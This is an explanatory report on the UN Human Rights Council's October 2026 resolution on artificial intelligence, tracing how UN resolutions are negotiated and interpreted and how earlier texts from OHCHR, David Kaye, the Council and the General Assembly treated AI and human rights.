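# The Human Rights Council's 2026 resolution on artificial intelligence and the UN texts and bodies that came before it

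## How the UN writes resolutions, and which of its bodies deal with AI

On 6 October 2026 the United Nations Human Rights Council, an intergovernmental body in Geneva, adopted resolution 63/15, its first resolution wholly about artificial intelligence (AI) and human rights. No member asked for a vote. The Council had already passed four resolutions on digital technology since 2019, and the UN General Assembly in New York had passed several on AI. How much the new resolution can add to these depends partly on what any UN resolution can do.

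### The Council, the Assembly and their experts

The UN General Assembly created the Council in 2006 through *Human Rights Council*, better known as resolution 60/251. The Council replaced the Commission on Human Rights and is a subsidiary organ of the Assembly with 47 member states. All UN members elect these states by secret ballot to three-year terms, and a state that has served two terms in a row cannot be re-elected immediately. The African and Asian groups hold 13 seats each, Latin America and the Caribbean eight, Western Europe and its associated states seven, and Eastern Europe six. Africa and Asia together thus have a majority, which matters whenever a draft touches on development or access to technology. The Council can debate, review each state's record, and make recommendations, including to the Assembly on how human rights law should develop, but it has no power to legislate.

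Each of the 193 member states has a vote in the General Assembly. Most drafts first go through one of its six main committees, and every state is a member of each. The First Committee handles disarmament and international security, including military uses of AI. The Second deals with economic questions and development, and the Third with social matters and human rights. The UN General Assembly's *Promotion and protection of human rights in the context of digital technologies* (2023), for instance, came through the Third Committee and covers subjects close to the Council's. Sponsors can also take a draft straight to the full Assembly, as they did with resolution 60/251.

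The Council's secretariat is the Office of the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights (OHCHR), whose staff write most of the reports that the Council requests. Outside experts also report to the Council, through the special procedures and the Advisory Committee. The special procedures are independent experts and working groups, each with a mandate on a theme or a country, within which they choose many of their own topics. One of them, the UN Working Group on Business and Human Rights (2025), reported to the Council on governments and companies that buy and deploy AI without developing it. The Advisory Committee, which has 18 members, has much less freedom. In resolution 5/1, its 2007 rulebook, the UN Human Rights Council described the committee as a "think-tank" that gives advice only on request and may not adopt resolutions. The committee meets for at most ten working days a year unless the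 Council approves more. At the Council's request, it wrote a report on new and emerging digital technologies, which the UN Human Rights Council (2021) took note of in resolution 47/23.

The Council can request a report from OHCHR, a special procedure or the Advisory Committee, and the Assembly can request one from the UN Secretary-General. Neither can give orders to the treaty bodies, the expert committees that monitor how states carry out human rights treaties.

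OHCHR, the UN human rights office, may not be able to produce every report the Council requests. In July 2025, the Council voiced concern over a letter from the High Commissioner listing mandated activities that his office could not deliver in 2025 or 2026 because the UN was short of cash, according to UN Geneva's *Human Rights Council concludes fifty-ninth regular session* (2025). A year later, the civil society alliance CIVICUS reported in its *Key highlights* (2026) that OHCHR had cut its monitoring work by half and that special rapporteurs had lost reports and country visits, though a recent General Assembly resolution might ease the pressure. These constraints matter for resolution 63/15, in which the Council asked OHCHR for a report within a year, according to La Télé's *IA : le Conseil des droits de l'homme alerte sur les risques humains* (2026).

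### From first draft to adoption

A core group of a few states drafts a resolution and runs the negotiation. For the Council's 2023 resolution on digital technologies, the group consisted of Austria, Brazil, Denmark, Morocco, Singapore and South Korea, according to Global Partners Digital (2023), an advocacy organisation that sent in written comments. The core group circulates a "zero draft" and holds informal consultations, where delegates propose changes to the wording. CIVICUS complains that most of these meetings take place only in person, that the online portal denies civil society access to zero drafts, and that nobody passes on the comments some states send in late.

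The core group then submits a formal draft, which has a symbol identifying its session and version. A French version of the 2023 text from the UN Human Rights Council (2023) has the symbol A/HRC/53/L.27/Rev.1, which means the first revision of draft 27 at the fifty-third session. It is dated 12 July, two days before the Council adopted the resolution. An asterisk in the text marks sponsors that are not members of the Council. Any UN member state may draft and sponsor a Council resolution, but only the Council's 47 members may vote on it.

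Other states can co-sponsor a resolution up to the decision and sometimes afterward. Co-sponsorship shows public support for a text but does not add to its legal force, and a government may vote for a text without co-sponsoring it. The United States led the General Assembly's first AI resolution in March 2024, with the backing of more than 120 other states (Mishra, 2024, *General Assembly adopts landmark resolution on artificial intelligence*).

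The UN Human Rights Council's *Summary record of the 34th meeting* (2024), which covers one afternoon of decisions in July 2024, shows how the Council handles a draft resolution. Hungary, which was not then a member, introduced a draft on judges and lawyers that dealt largely with AI in the courts. The Maldives said the sponsors had held two rounds of informal consultations and talked with individual states. The President announced that 14 more states had joined the sponsors and that the draft would cost the UN nothing extra. Lithuania, Costa Rica and China spoke in its favour, and the Council adopted it without a vote.

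Sponsors can still change the wording at this point by reading out an oral revision, so the last printed draft is not always what passes. In March 2026 the Council adopted an orally revised text on Iran's attacks on its neighbours, as UN Geneva's *Le Conseil des droits de l'homme achève les travaux* (2026) records. Opponents can propose amendments, and any member can ask for a vote. At the 2024 meeting Belgium, speaking for the European Union's members on the Council, asked for a vote on a draft on international cooperation, which passed by 31 votes to 14 with two abstentions.

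The Council adopts most texts by consensus, which means only that no state insisted on a vote. At its session of early 2026, it adopted 28 of 38 texts this way, according to the Universal Rights Group's *Report on the 61st session of the Human Rights Council* (2026). A state with reservations can deliver an explanation of position, which puts its own reading of the text on record. It can go further and dissociate itself from the consensus, which lets the text pass without that state's agreement. China and India did this with the 2023 resolution on digital technologies, according to *UN rights council calls for AI transparency*, an Agence France-Presse report in Manila Bulletin. China's delegate objected to "controversial content". The resolution ends with the note "Adopted without a vote" and doesn't mention that the two states dissociated themselves.

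### How to read one

The UN Human Rights Council's *New and emerging digital technologies and human rights* (2023) is a useful example of how a resolution is written. Its number, 53/29, means it is the twenty-ninth resolution of the Council's fifty-third session. Grammatically, the whole document is one sentence with the Council as its subject. The preamble gives reasons and context in phrases that begin with words such as "Recalling", "Recognizing" and "Mindful". The numbered operative paragraphs follow, each with a main verb.

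Where a statement appears in a resolution matters a good deal. The bluntest statement on AI in resolution 53/29, that certain applications "present an unacceptable risk to human rights", is in the preamble, where it requests no action. One of the nine operative paragraphs is on AI, and in it the Council merely "highlights" the need for safeguards such as human oversight and effective remedies.

Diplomats choose the verbs in a resolution carefully. The examples below come from resolution 53/29, except for "calls upon", which comes from the law professor Yuval Shany's summary of resolution 63/15 in the Institute for Ethics in AI's *Towards a global AI human rights law*.

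| Verb | What the Council did with it | Effect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| recalls | Recalled its 2021 resolution on the same subject | Ties the new text to older ones |
| notes | Noted the Secretary-General's call to put human rights at the centre of digital regulation | Acknowledges, without approval or disapproval |
| encourages | Encouraged states and others to discuss how the Council could work better on technology | An invitation |
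| calls upon | Called upon states to consider human rights when they write rules for AI | A firmer political appeal, still without legal force |
| requests | Requested OHCHR to map the UN's human rights work on digital technology and find the gaps | Gives UN staff a task, usually with a deadline |
| decides | Decided "to remain seized of the matter" | Settles something within the Council's own power; here, the subject stays open for further action |

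The relative strength of the verbs in UN resolutions is mostly set by custom. The exception is "notes" and "takes note of", which the General Assembly declared in 2001 to express neither approval nor disapproval. To interpret the other verbs, a reader has to look at whom they address. In resolution 53/29, all three paragraphs that begin with "requests" concern the High Commissioner or OHCHR, while the Council uses "encourages" for states. This is the usual pattern, because the Council can direct the UN's own staff but can only appeal to governments. Even "decides", the strongest verb, can introduce a minor step. The Assembly used it to create the Council in 2006, and the Council used it in 2023 to keep an item open.

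### What binds and what does not

At the July 2024 meeting, the United States delegate expressed the standard view when she said that the draft under discussion, "like all Council resolutions, was non-binding". She said it created no rights or obligations and did not change treaty law or customary law (the unwritten rules that states follow out of a sense of legal duty).

A Human Rights Council resolution is not binding in itself, but it usually refers often to law that is. The main examples are two treaties that the General Assembly adopted in 1966. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights covers areas such as privacy, free expression and fair trials, and the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights covers work, health and education. Each binds only the states that have ratified it. China has signed but not ratified the first, and the United States has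 signed but not ratified the second, so the two leading AI powers are bound by different covenants.

Two sentences in the same resolution can therefore differ in legal weight. If the Council writes that AI must not violate privacy, states that are party to the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights already have that duty under Article 17. But the word "explainable", which the Council might apply to AI-supported decisions, appears in neither that covenant nor the one on economic, social and cultural rights. A lawyer could try to derive explainability from the right to a fair hearing or to a remedy, and the resolution would support that argument without settling it.

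Non-binding wording can gain legal weight later, and most of the hope for texts like resolution 63/15 rests on this. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights was non-binding when the Assembly adopted it as a resolution in 1948, and negotiators later turned most of its contents into the two binding covenants. The International Court of Justice held in 1996 that even non-binding Assembly resolutions can be evidence that a customary rule exists or is emerging. The Council recognised a right to a clean and healthy environment in 2021, the Assembly followed in 2022, and the Court took up that right in its 2025 opinion on climate change. CIVICUS reports that by July 2026 the Council was citing that opinion in a climate resolution.

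Negotiators reuse "agreed language", phrases that states have accepted before, because those are the hardest to oppose. The formula that people have the same rights online as offline dates from a Council resolution of 2012. It is in resolution 53/29, and the UN Human Rights Council (2023) used it again three months later in a resolution on privacy. AI texts are now reused in the same way in work on related subjects. The sponsors of a draft on disinformation before the UN Human Rights Council (2026) cited the Assembly's 2024 resolution on AI. Governments clearly care about this reuse. At the 2024 meeting, the United States stated that wording on technology transfer "did not serve as a precedent for future negotiated documents".

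Repeating an idea in resolutions achieves little, however, if states do not agree on it. Cuba has long sought recognition of international solidarity as a human right. Its 2024 resolution passed by 29 votes to 14 with four abstentions, according to the UN Human Rights Council's record. Chile, which had voted for earlier versions, abstained because it doubted the legal basis. A declaration on the subject was due before the Council in mid-2026, but nobody put it forward for adoption.

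The Council can also start work on a treaty directly. At the same 2024 meeting, Sierra Leone introduced a draft to set up a working group on a new protocol about free education, arguing that "political commitment without the force of law was not enough". Such a protocol would bind only the states that ratified it.

### The duties of states and the responsibilities of companies

Human rights lawyers divide a state's duties into respecting, protecting and fulfilling rights. To respect a right, the state must not violate it itself, for example through unlawful facial recognition by its police. To protect it, the state must keep others, including companies, from doing harm. To fulfil it, the state must take positive steps, such as funding a court or regulator that can hear complaints about automated decisions. A June 2026 OHCHR report used this scheme to set out what states owe at each stage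 of an AI system's life, according to the University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *United Nations High Commissioner for Human Rights* (2026).

Companies build most AI, but they are not parties to the covenants. The UN addresses this gap through the Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the Council endorsed in 2011. They rest on the state's duty to protect human rights, the company's responsibility to respect them, and access to remedy for people who suffer harm. The Principles use "responsibility" rather than "duty" for companies because they are not law. As the Council summarized them in resolution 53/29, a business should avoid causing or contributing to harm. It should also try to prevent or mitigate harm directly linked to its products through its business relationships, even if it did not contribute to that harm. For an AI developer, this can include harm that a customer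 causes with its model.

Companies meet this responsibility through human rights due diligence. A company looks for actual and potential harm to people, acts on what it finds, tracks whether the action worked, and reports publicly on how it deals with the problem. It then repeats the process, because a system that was harmless in one setting may cause harm in another. Unlike ordinary corporate due diligence, which covers risks to the company, human rights due diligence covers risks to other people's rights. A human rights impact assessment is a narrower study of the likely effects of a particular system or project, often made before launch. It supplies only the first step of due diligence. For example, a firm that assesses a hiring tool once but never checks whom it rejects has not done due diligence.

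UN bodies give the Principles different weight. In resolution 53/29, the Council encouraged states and companies to implement them. The Assembly only took note of them in its 2024 AI resolution, according to the copy kept by the Emerging Technology Observatory. France in 2017 and Germany in 2021 went further than either body by passing laws that require large companies to carry out human rights due diligence in their supply chains.

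## 2018 to 2023: AI enters the Council's work on digital technology

The Council's first two resolutions on new and emerging digital technologies, in 2019 and 2021, do not contain the words "artificial intelligence". AI was the main addition to the third, in July 2023. Much of what the Council then wrote about AI came from independent experts and OHCHR staff, who had been publishing on it since 2018.

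### David Kaye's report of 2018

In 2018, David Kaye, an American law professor, was the Council's special rapporteur on freedom of opinion and expression. His report to the General Assembly, *Promotion and protection of the right to freedom of opinion and expression* (Kaye, 2018), examined how AI affects the information people find and share online. It focused on the ranking of search results and news feeds, the automatic removal of posts, and targeted advertising.

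Kaye's legal argument starts from Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. The article allows states to restrict freedom of expression by law if the restriction is necessary and proportionate and serves one of a few listed aims, such as national security, but it allows no restriction on the freedom to hold an opinion. So if a dominant search engine's ranking amounted to interference with how people form opinions, no public interest could justify it. Kaye did not conclude that ranking amounted to interference. He pointed out that newspaper editors have always chosen what goes on the front page and that there was hardly any case law on interference with opinion. He asked only that companies explain how they select and personalize content.

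He was more definite about expression. He said moderation software could not judge context or irony, and that platforms would tend to remove too much because a platform loses little by doing so. Instagram's filter had classed the word "Mexican" as a slur because it often appeared near "illegal" in the training data. People affected by such errors had little recourse. Many did not know that an algorithm had made the decision, experts could not always reconstruct its logic, and some complaints went to another automated system.

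Kaye also objected to the trend toward AI ethics codes. He thought they could help work through particular problems but could not replace human rights law, which binds every state. He also suspected that companies' enthusiasm for ethics often hid resistance to regulation. He did not want a general AI law either, because he thought it might not suit a fast-changing field. He preferred rules for particular sectors and better use of existing data protection law.

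Kaye recommended that governments consult the public and assess the effects on human rights before they buy or deploy an AI system, and that outside experts then audit it regularly. He said companies should tell users when AI is making or shaping a decision, publish figures on removals and appeals, have humans review complaints, and make all their AI code auditable. Companies had objected that audits would expose trade secrets. Kaye answered that they could deposit an algorithm with experts bound to confidentiality, or show it privately to a regulator, as makers of gambling machines already did in Australia and New Zealand.

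The report does not call for banning or suspending any kind of AI. A year later, Kaye asked for a moratorium on export licences for surveillance technology, and OHCHR then extended that idea to AI.

### Two resolutions that do not name AI

South Korea began the UN Human Rights Council's series of resolutions on new technologies in 2019, with Austria, Brazil, Denmark, Morocco and Singapore. The Council adopted resolution 41/11 without a vote on 11 July that year. Its five operative paragraphs deal only with procedure and set no standards. The Council asked its Advisory Committee to study the "impacts, opportunities and challenges" of new digital technologies within existing resources, and scheduled a panel discussion for 2020. In the preamble, it acknowledged that the effects of rapid technological change "are not fully understood".

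The study appeared in May 2021 as the UN Human Rights Council Advisory Committee's *Possible impacts, opportunities and challenges of new and emerging digital technologies* (2021). When the committee's head, Ajai Malhotra, presented it that September, the problems he listed were excessive data collection, poor cybersecurity, false information, hate speech, mass surveillance, overreaching internet regulation, and the exclusion of people without digital access. The committee concluded that a "three-pillar approach" could close the gaps in the existing human rights framework. The pillars were a holistic understanding of technology, a holistic approach to human rights, and holistic governance, according to the Geneva Centre's *Interactive dialogue with the Human Rights Council Advisory Committee* (2021). The committee also called for a systematic review of the UN's work on technology and human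 rights.

This advice is so general that it is hard to disagree with or apply. The report also got little attention the day it was discussed, because delegates discussed it together with reports on terrorism, racial equality and the representation of women, and most of the speakers the Geneva Centre summarized addressed those other subjects. But the preambles of the Council's 2021 and 2023 resolutions both include the phrase "holistic understanding of technology and holistic governance" from the committee's report.

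The same six states led the second resolution, 47/23, of 13 July 2021. Unlike the first, it went to a vote, and the UN Human Rights Council adopted it by 44 votes to none, with China, Eritrea and Venezuela abstaining. India and Russia voted in favour. The Council stressed the need for safeguards and human oversight, which it had not mentioned in 2019, and criticised some responses to the COVID-19 pandemic, such as internet shutdowns and unlawful surveillance. It still did not name AI. It asked OHCHR to hold two expert consultations, one on technology companies and one on technical standards, and to report on each. These topics were much narrower than the question it had given the Advisory Committee, and the resulting reports were more useful.

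OHCHR (2022) wrote the report on companies after a two-day consultation that March. It also drew on its B-Tech Project, which works out what the Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights mean for technology firms. The tasks OHCHR discussed for governments include helping companies to keep foreign governments from misusing products with surveillance capabilities. Governments should also encourage companies, and where appropriate require them, to report on how they deal with harm to people's rights. OHCHR noted that a credible complaints procedure provides remedies and also improves a company's due diligence by revealing harm that its own assessments have missed.

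OHCHR's *Human rights and technical standard-setting processes for new and emerging digital technologies* (2023) showed how engineers' choices in setting standards can affect human rights for decades. A technical standard is an agreed, repeatable way of doing something, such as sending a web page or connecting a phone to a network. Compliance is usually voluntary, but a product that doesn't follow the main standards may not sell, and governments sometimes make a standard compulsory or accept compliance as evidence of lawful behaviour. Several basic internet protocols have no built-in encryption, which helped make mass surveillance possible. But an error code introduced in 2015 shows users when a page is unavailable for legal reasons, which makes censorship easier to detect and challenge.

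On AI, OHCHR pointed to an engineers' association's standard on finding and removing bias in algorithms. Such standards matter because a law may require a system to be fair or accurate without defining either word, which leaves much of the definition to the people who write the standard, many of whom work for the companies concerned. OHCHR advised governments not to endorse standards that could harm human rights, according to *UN report calls for new era for digital governance* from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops the internet's main technical standards and whose chair took part in the consultation. Other recommendations address the standards organisations and those who take part in their work, according to CADE's *Relationship between human rights and technical standards explored in report*.

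### OHCHR's call for a moratorium

The Council had meanwhile taken up AI by name in its resolutions on privacy, a separate series. In resolution 42/15 of September 2019, it asked the High Commissioner to organize an expert seminar and prepare a report on how AI, including profiling and automated decision-making, might affect the right to privacy. The seminar took place online in May 2020. The report, OHCHR's *The right to privacy in the digital age* (2021), was due that autumn but came out a year late, in September 2021. It remains the source of the UN human rights system's best-known demand on AI.

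OHCHR's working definition of AI, taken from Kaye, was a "constellation" of technologies that let computers complement or replace people in specific tasks. Its first concern was that AI gives companies and governments a reason to collect as much personal information as they can and keep it for uses nobody has thought of yet. From this information they can infer things people never disclosed, such as their health or political views. The inferences are only probabilities, but officials and managers may treat them as facts. Even a small error rate harms many people when a system processes millions of cases. Some tools do not work at all. A review of hundreds of AI tools for diagnosing COVID-19 or predicting its risks had found none fit for clinical use.

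OHCHR then examined four areas in which governments and companies were already using AI.

In policing, criminal justice and border control, prediction tools rely on records such as past arrests. If the police have concentrated on a minority, the software is likely to send them back to the same people. OHCHR held that an AI prediction should not by itself count as reasonable suspicion. It was especially worried about remote facial recognition, which lets the authorities identify and follow people in public and may discourage people from attending a protest. It also found no solid scientific basis for using software to infer emotions from faces.

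In public services, the main example was a Dutch system for detecting welfare fraud. It let authorities combine previously separate data on employment, housing, education, benefits and health insurance. They targeted poor and minority neighbourhoods with it. A court stopped the system because it infringed the right to privacy.

Employers were using AI to hire, monitor and dismiss people. Hiring software that learns from a workforce of white, middle-aged men will mark down equally qualified applicants who are not like them. Employees may also have little choice about surveillance if they would lose their jobs for refusing it.

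OHCHR looked at the systems that rank and recommend content online. These systems favoured sensational material, and on social media platforms they had suggested survivors of violence as potential friends to the perpetrators, and perpetrators to survivors.

In OHCHR's view, existing law already determined how to respond to these problems. A state that interferes with privacy needs a legal basis and a legitimate aim. The measure must be necessary and proportionate, and it must leave the essence of the right intact. Officials therefore have to ask whether a system would achieve its aim, how important that aim is, how the system would affect people, and whether something less intrusive would work as well. Because some measures fail this test however carefully they are carried out, prohibiting certain uses of AI requires no new principle of AI law. One of OHCHR's examples of such a measure is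 requiring welfare recipients to give biometric data without offering an alternative.

On this basis OHCHR recommended measures of different severity:

- States should ban AI applications that they cannot operate in line with human rights law. OHCHR's examples were social scoring by governments and systems that sort people on discriminatory grounds.
- They should suspend the sale and use of AI systems that carry a high risk to human rights until adequate safeguards are in place.
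- They should suspend remote biometric recognition in public spaces at least until the authorities can show that it meets privacy standards and has no significant problems of accuracy or discrimination.
- For everything else, the legal requirements should become stricter as the risk increases.

The moratorium, the most interesting of these, reverses the usual order, in which a government deploys a system and its critics must then prove harm. Because it can end, it is also easier to defend than a ban when the evidence is incomplete. Its weakness is that OHCHR gave no threshold for "high risk" and did not say who should judge whether safeguards are adequate. OHCHR did name priority areas for regulators, including law enforcement, social protection, employment, health care and finance. But a government that wanted to keep a system could still call its risk moderate or its safeguards adequate.

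Other recommendations cover systems that remain in use. States should require "adequate explainability" for AI-supported decisions that can significantly affect human rights, keep public registers of AI tools in sensitive areas, and avoid systems that have serious effects and that nobody can properly audit. Both states and companies should carry out human rights due diligence throughout a system's life cycle.

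The press mostly reported the call for a moratorium, as in DW's *UN urges moratorium on some AI systems* (2021). The International Commission of Jurists, an organisation of judges and lawyers, told the Council that it supported the proposed ban on applications that do not comply with human rights law (*UN: ICJ supports ban on non-human rights compliant AI apps*). The report came out more than a year before ChatGPT, so it covers systems that predict, classify and recommend, and hardly mentions those that generate text or images.

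Two months later, in November 2021, the member states of UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, adopted a Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence. It is not binding, but it covers far more subjects than the OHCHR report, including education, culture and the environment. It includes a request that governments assess the ethical impact of AI systems and a clear prohibition on using AI for social scoring or mass surveillance. OHCHR had cited a draft of the Recommendation to support its own position on social scoring. UNESCO's members based their ethical principles largely on human rights, although Kaye had feared that ethics would displace human rights. In 2023 the Council noted the adoption of the Recommendation but did not repeat its prohibition.

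### Resolution 53/29

ChatGPT had been public for about seven months when the new-technologies resolution came up for renewal in mid-2023. According to Global Partners Digital's *Guardrails and coordination on AI* (2023), the core group, still the same six states, decided to concentrate on AI. The organisation described this as a move from diagnosis to a more substantive approach. The Council adopted the new text as resolution 53/29 on 14 July 2023.

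In the central provision, the third operative paragraph, the UN Human Rights Council stressed that human rights need protection "throughout the lifecycle of artificial intelligence systems". The life cycle runs from the first idea through design and use to "further deployment", which means reusing an existing system, perhaps in a new setting. Covering the whole life cycle matters because different people control different stages. A developer who picks unrepresentative training data and a police force that later uses the finished system can both cause discrimination, and a rule that covered only one of them would leave out discrimination caused by the other.

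The Council then listed six things that need particular attention. The first covers the safety of AI systems, along with impact assessments, due diligence, effective remedies, human oversight and legal responsibility. The second is discrimination, where the Council mentioned Indigenous Peoples, people in rural areas and people who are economically disadvantaged, in addition to the usual grounds such as race and gender.

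The Council favoured "adequate explainability of artificial intelligence-supported decisions", depending on the level of risk to human rights. The phrase is almost identical to the one OHCHR used in 2021. "Supported" includes cases where a human official signs the decision but relies on a software recommendation. "Adequate" is much less clear. A person who has lost a benefit may want to know which facts counted against her and what would have changed the outcome, while an auditor would want to know how the model performs across thousands of cases. The Council did not specify which kind of explanation it meant, and a government could claim that either satisfies the wording.

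Data comes up twice. To prevent discrimination, training data should be accurate, relevant and representative, and someone should audit it for bias. Separately, when states collect, use, share, archive or delete data for AI, they should comply with human rights law, and companies doing the same should follow the Guiding Principles. A system can meet one requirement and fail the other. For example, developers might make a facial recognition model work equally well for every ethnic group by collecting photographs of people from each group without their permission.

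States should also strengthen, "as necessary", their capacity to supervise AI and enforce the rules. The Council encouraged research into how AI can help moderate content without spreading disinformation or restricting legitimate expression, which had been one of Kaye's main concerns.

The core group did not get, or did not seek, everything that civil society wanted. Global Partners Digital and the free-speech organisation Article 19 had pressed for a recommendation to halt or ban AI applications that are incompatible with human rights law, as OHCHR had proposed. Instead, the preamble states that certain applications present an "unacceptable risk". Global Partners Digital regretted this. It also regretted that the text did not clearly state that safeguards must be in place before a system is released, and did not mention migrants and refugees, who often encounter AI at borders.

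However, it reads the "unacceptable risk" passage a little generously, treating behavioural prediction and the scoring of individuals as examples of unacceptable applications. The text adopted by the UN Human Rights Council lists them earlier in the sentence, alongside facial recognition and realistic synthetic images, as uses that "can entail serious risks" without appropriate safeguards. The Council never said which applications are unacceptable, so a state can agree with the statement and still object to every attempt to apply it. *UN HRC resolutions offer crucial safeguards for civil society* (2023), from ECNL, a European organisation that works on the law affecting civil society, also noted that the Council had stopped short of a ban or moratorium.

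At the adoption, South Korean ambassador Yun Seong-deok emphasised the life-cycle approach, and his US counterpart, Michele Taylor, called the text a step forward for the Council, according to an Agence France-Presse (AFP) report in Manila Bulletin. China dissociated itself from the consensus, roughly the same position it took in 2021, when it abstained. India also dissociated itself, which was a real change because it had voted for the 2021 resolution. AFP gave no reason for India's decision. The new text had therefore lost the backing of the world's most populous country, although its adoption without a vote looks like growing support compared with the 2021 result of 44 votes in favour and three abstentions.

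The Council also asked the High Commissioner to expand OHCHR's capacity to advise governments and other UN bodies on technology, including AI. It asked OHCHR to map the UN's human rights work on digital technology, and OHCHR later found a coordination gap in that work, according to the Geneva Centre (2024). The Council also requested a further report on technology companies, which OHCHR presented in 2025 with a focus on AI, according to the University of Padova Human Rights Centre. The Council adopted a fourth resolution in the series that same year.

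### The privacy resolution of October 2023

Three months after resolution 53/29, the Council returned to AI in its privacy series with *Right to privacy in the digital age* (2023), or resolution 54/21. It is stronger than 53/29 on several points because the Council addressed much of it to states, using "calls upon", and to companies, using "encourages". For instance, the Council asked companies to use representative, legally collected training data and to tell oversight bodies promptly when they detect misuse of their products. Unlike 53/29, the resolution has no paragraph wholly devoted to AI standards.

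Both 2023 resolutions draw on OHCHR's recommendations of 2021, and the changes in wording show how much the states were prepared to accept.

| Subject | OHCHR, September 2021 | Resolution 53/29, July 2023 | Resolution 54/21, October 2023 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI that cannot comply with human rights law | States should ban it | "Certain applications" present an unacceptable risk (preamble) | Some applications "may not be compatible" with human rights law |
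| Other high-risk AI | States should suspend sale and use until safeguards exist | No suspension; impact assessments, due diligence and remedies | No suspension; states should regulate the sale and export of surveillance technology |
| Remote biometric recognition | States should suspend it in public spaces | Facial recognition carries serious risks without safeguards (preamble) | "Serious concerns" about proportionality; states should ensure that it does not enable unlawful surveillance |
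| Explainability | States should require it where decisions can significantly affect rights | The Council highlights the need to promote it, according to risk | The Council encourages companies to promote it |
| Due diligence over the life cycle | States and companies should carry it out systematically | One of several safeguards to which states and others should pay attention | The Council encourages states and, where applicable, companies to carry it out systematically |

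The Council dropped the moratorium and kept due diligence most fully, repeating OHCHR's sentence on it almost word for word in resolution 54/21. This is not surprising, since due diligence lets a government or company keep using a system while looking for problems, whereas a moratorium would require it to stop.

The two statements about unacceptable AI are harder to rank. The one in the preamble of resolution 53/29 is categorical, but "unacceptable risk" has no fixed meaning in human rights law. In resolution 54/21 the Council wrote only that some applications "may not" be compatible with that law, but it wrote this in an operative paragraph, and lawyers have an established way to test compatibility. The Council applied part of that test when it questioned whether remote biometric surveillance is proportionate, given how intrusive it is and how many people it affects. Delegates probably found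 it easier to be specific in 54/21 because they were working with a single right and decades of interpretation, while a resolution on technology in general has to cover all rights.

### Which text came first

The Council asked for a seminar and a report on AI in resolution 42/15, almost four years before it adopted resolution 53/29 in 2023. OHCHR cited that request in the opening paragraph of its 2021 report. AFP's description of resolution 53/29 as the Council's "first look at the development of AI" is therefore wrong if taken literally. Resolution 53/29 was the first in the new-technologies series to refer explicitly to AI, as ECNL said and the wording of resolutions 41/11 and 47/23 confirms.

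Resolution 63/15 of October 2026 is also the first that the Council devoted entirely to AI and its effects on human rights in general. Resolution 53/29 has only one operative paragraph specifically on AI, and resolutions 42/15 and 54/21 cover AI as part of the larger subject of privacy. The Council's 2024 text on AI in the courts was part of its work on judges and lawyers.

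## 2023 and 2024: the General Assembly's first resolutions on AI

In December 2023 the General Assembly asked governments to stop using certain kinds of AI, which the Human Rights Council had not done that year. The request was in a resolution on human rights and digital technology, and the Assembly repeated it in March 2024 in a resolution led by the United States. China followed in July with a resolution on helping developing countries build and use AI. In September the member states adopted the Global Digital Compact, a much longer agreement in which they promised two new UN bodies on AI.

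### Resolution 78/213: human rights and digital technology

The General Assembly adopted resolution 78/213 without a vote on 19 December 2023. Czechia submitted it together with Mexico, South Africa, the Maldives and the Netherlands. According to the Czech Ministry of Foreign Affairs, it was the first General Assembly initiative to focus comprehensively on human rights and digital technologies. The Assembly's older resolutions on digital privacy dealt with a single right. Most of the text is about the internet, with paragraphs on shutdowns, encryption, surveillance, disinformation and unequal access. Only three of the 22 operative paragraphs mention AI.

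Those three are firmer than the Council's language in July. In resolution 53/29 the Council "highlighted" the need for safeguards, whereas the UN General Assembly called on states and, where applicable, others to carry out human rights due diligence on digital technologies, including AI. This should include "regular, comprehensive" impact assessments at every stage from conception to sale, procurement and operation, so a ministry that buys a finished system should assess it too. States and others should also promote "adequate explainability", the phrase OHCHR had used in 2021, and have safeguards in place before they design or run a digital or biometric identity scheme. Global Partners Digital had regretted that the Council did not clearly say that safeguards should come before release. The Assembly did say so, but only for identity schemes.

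In its most important request, paragraph 20(b), the Assembly called on states and others to "refrain from or cease the use of" AI applications that are "impossible to operate" within human rights law or that create "undue risks" for those rights, "unless and until" adequate safeguards are in place.

The Assembly combined in one sentence the ban and the suspension that OHCHR had recommended separately in 2021. Grammatically, "unless and until" could apply both to AI applications that nobody can operate lawfully and to risky ones, but it makes little sense for the first kind, because no safeguards could make them lawful. The more natural reading is that the Assembly wanted states to give up those applications for good and to suspend the risky ones, which is close to what OHCHR had proposed and the Council had left out.

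The Assembly's wording still has two weaknesses. Like OHCHR's report, it includes no test for when a risk is undue and does not specify who should decide. And OHCHR had wanted states to suspend both the sale and use of high-risk AI, but the Assembly mentioned only use. A government could stop its own police from using a system and still let a domestic company export it. However, the same subparagraph begins with a general call to prevent harm from AI systems, which a lawyer might stretch to cover exports.

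### Resolution 78/265: the American text

Resolution 78/265, adopted on 21 March 2024, was the General Assembly's first resolution wholly about AI. Journalists and officials usually call it the first global agreement on AI, and one US official described it as the "first-ever truly global consensus document on AI", according to Arab News' *UN adopts first global artificial intelligence resolution* (2024). However, UNESCO's members had agreed on their Recommendation on AI ethics in 2021, when the United States was not a member.

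The UN General Assembly's *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems for sustainable development* (2024) focuses on development throughout. The Assembly first resolved to bridge "the artificial intelligence and other digital divides" between and within countries. It then resolved to promote trustworthy AI to speed up progress on the 17 Sustainable Development Goals, the UN's targets for 2030 on poverty, health, climate and other matters. In paragraph 4 it called for help to developing countries with training, connectivity, research funding and computing resources. Development also comes first in the preamble's list of possible harms, where slower progress towards the Goals appears before discrimination, loss of privacy, accidents and malicious use. The South Centre (2024), a think tank of developing countries, thought the Assembly had presented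 AI positively and had not sufficiently recognised its risks.

The Assembly put the limit to civilian AI in an odd place, the definition of "safe, secure and trustworthy" systems. These are systems "in the non-military domain" that are also human-centric, reliable, explainable, privacy preserving and respectful of human rights, among other qualities, so the phrase sets both a scope and a standard. Paragraph 5, on human rights, covers "artificial intelligence systems" without the three adjectives, but this is weak evidence that it extends to military AI. A system that cannot comply with human rights law is hardly trustworthy, so the drafters had to drop the adjectives there whatever scope they had in mind.

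In paragraph 5 the Assembly repeated its December request almost word for word, but added a special concern for people "in vulnerable situations" and dropped the "unless and until" clause. Without that clause the request looks stricter, because it no longer includes a condition under which a state may resume using the system. The practical difference is probably small, since a government that has added safeguards can say that the risk is no longer undue. The request also became more prominent. It went from one subparagraph in a long text about the internet to the main human rights provision in a resolution that newspapers around the world reported.

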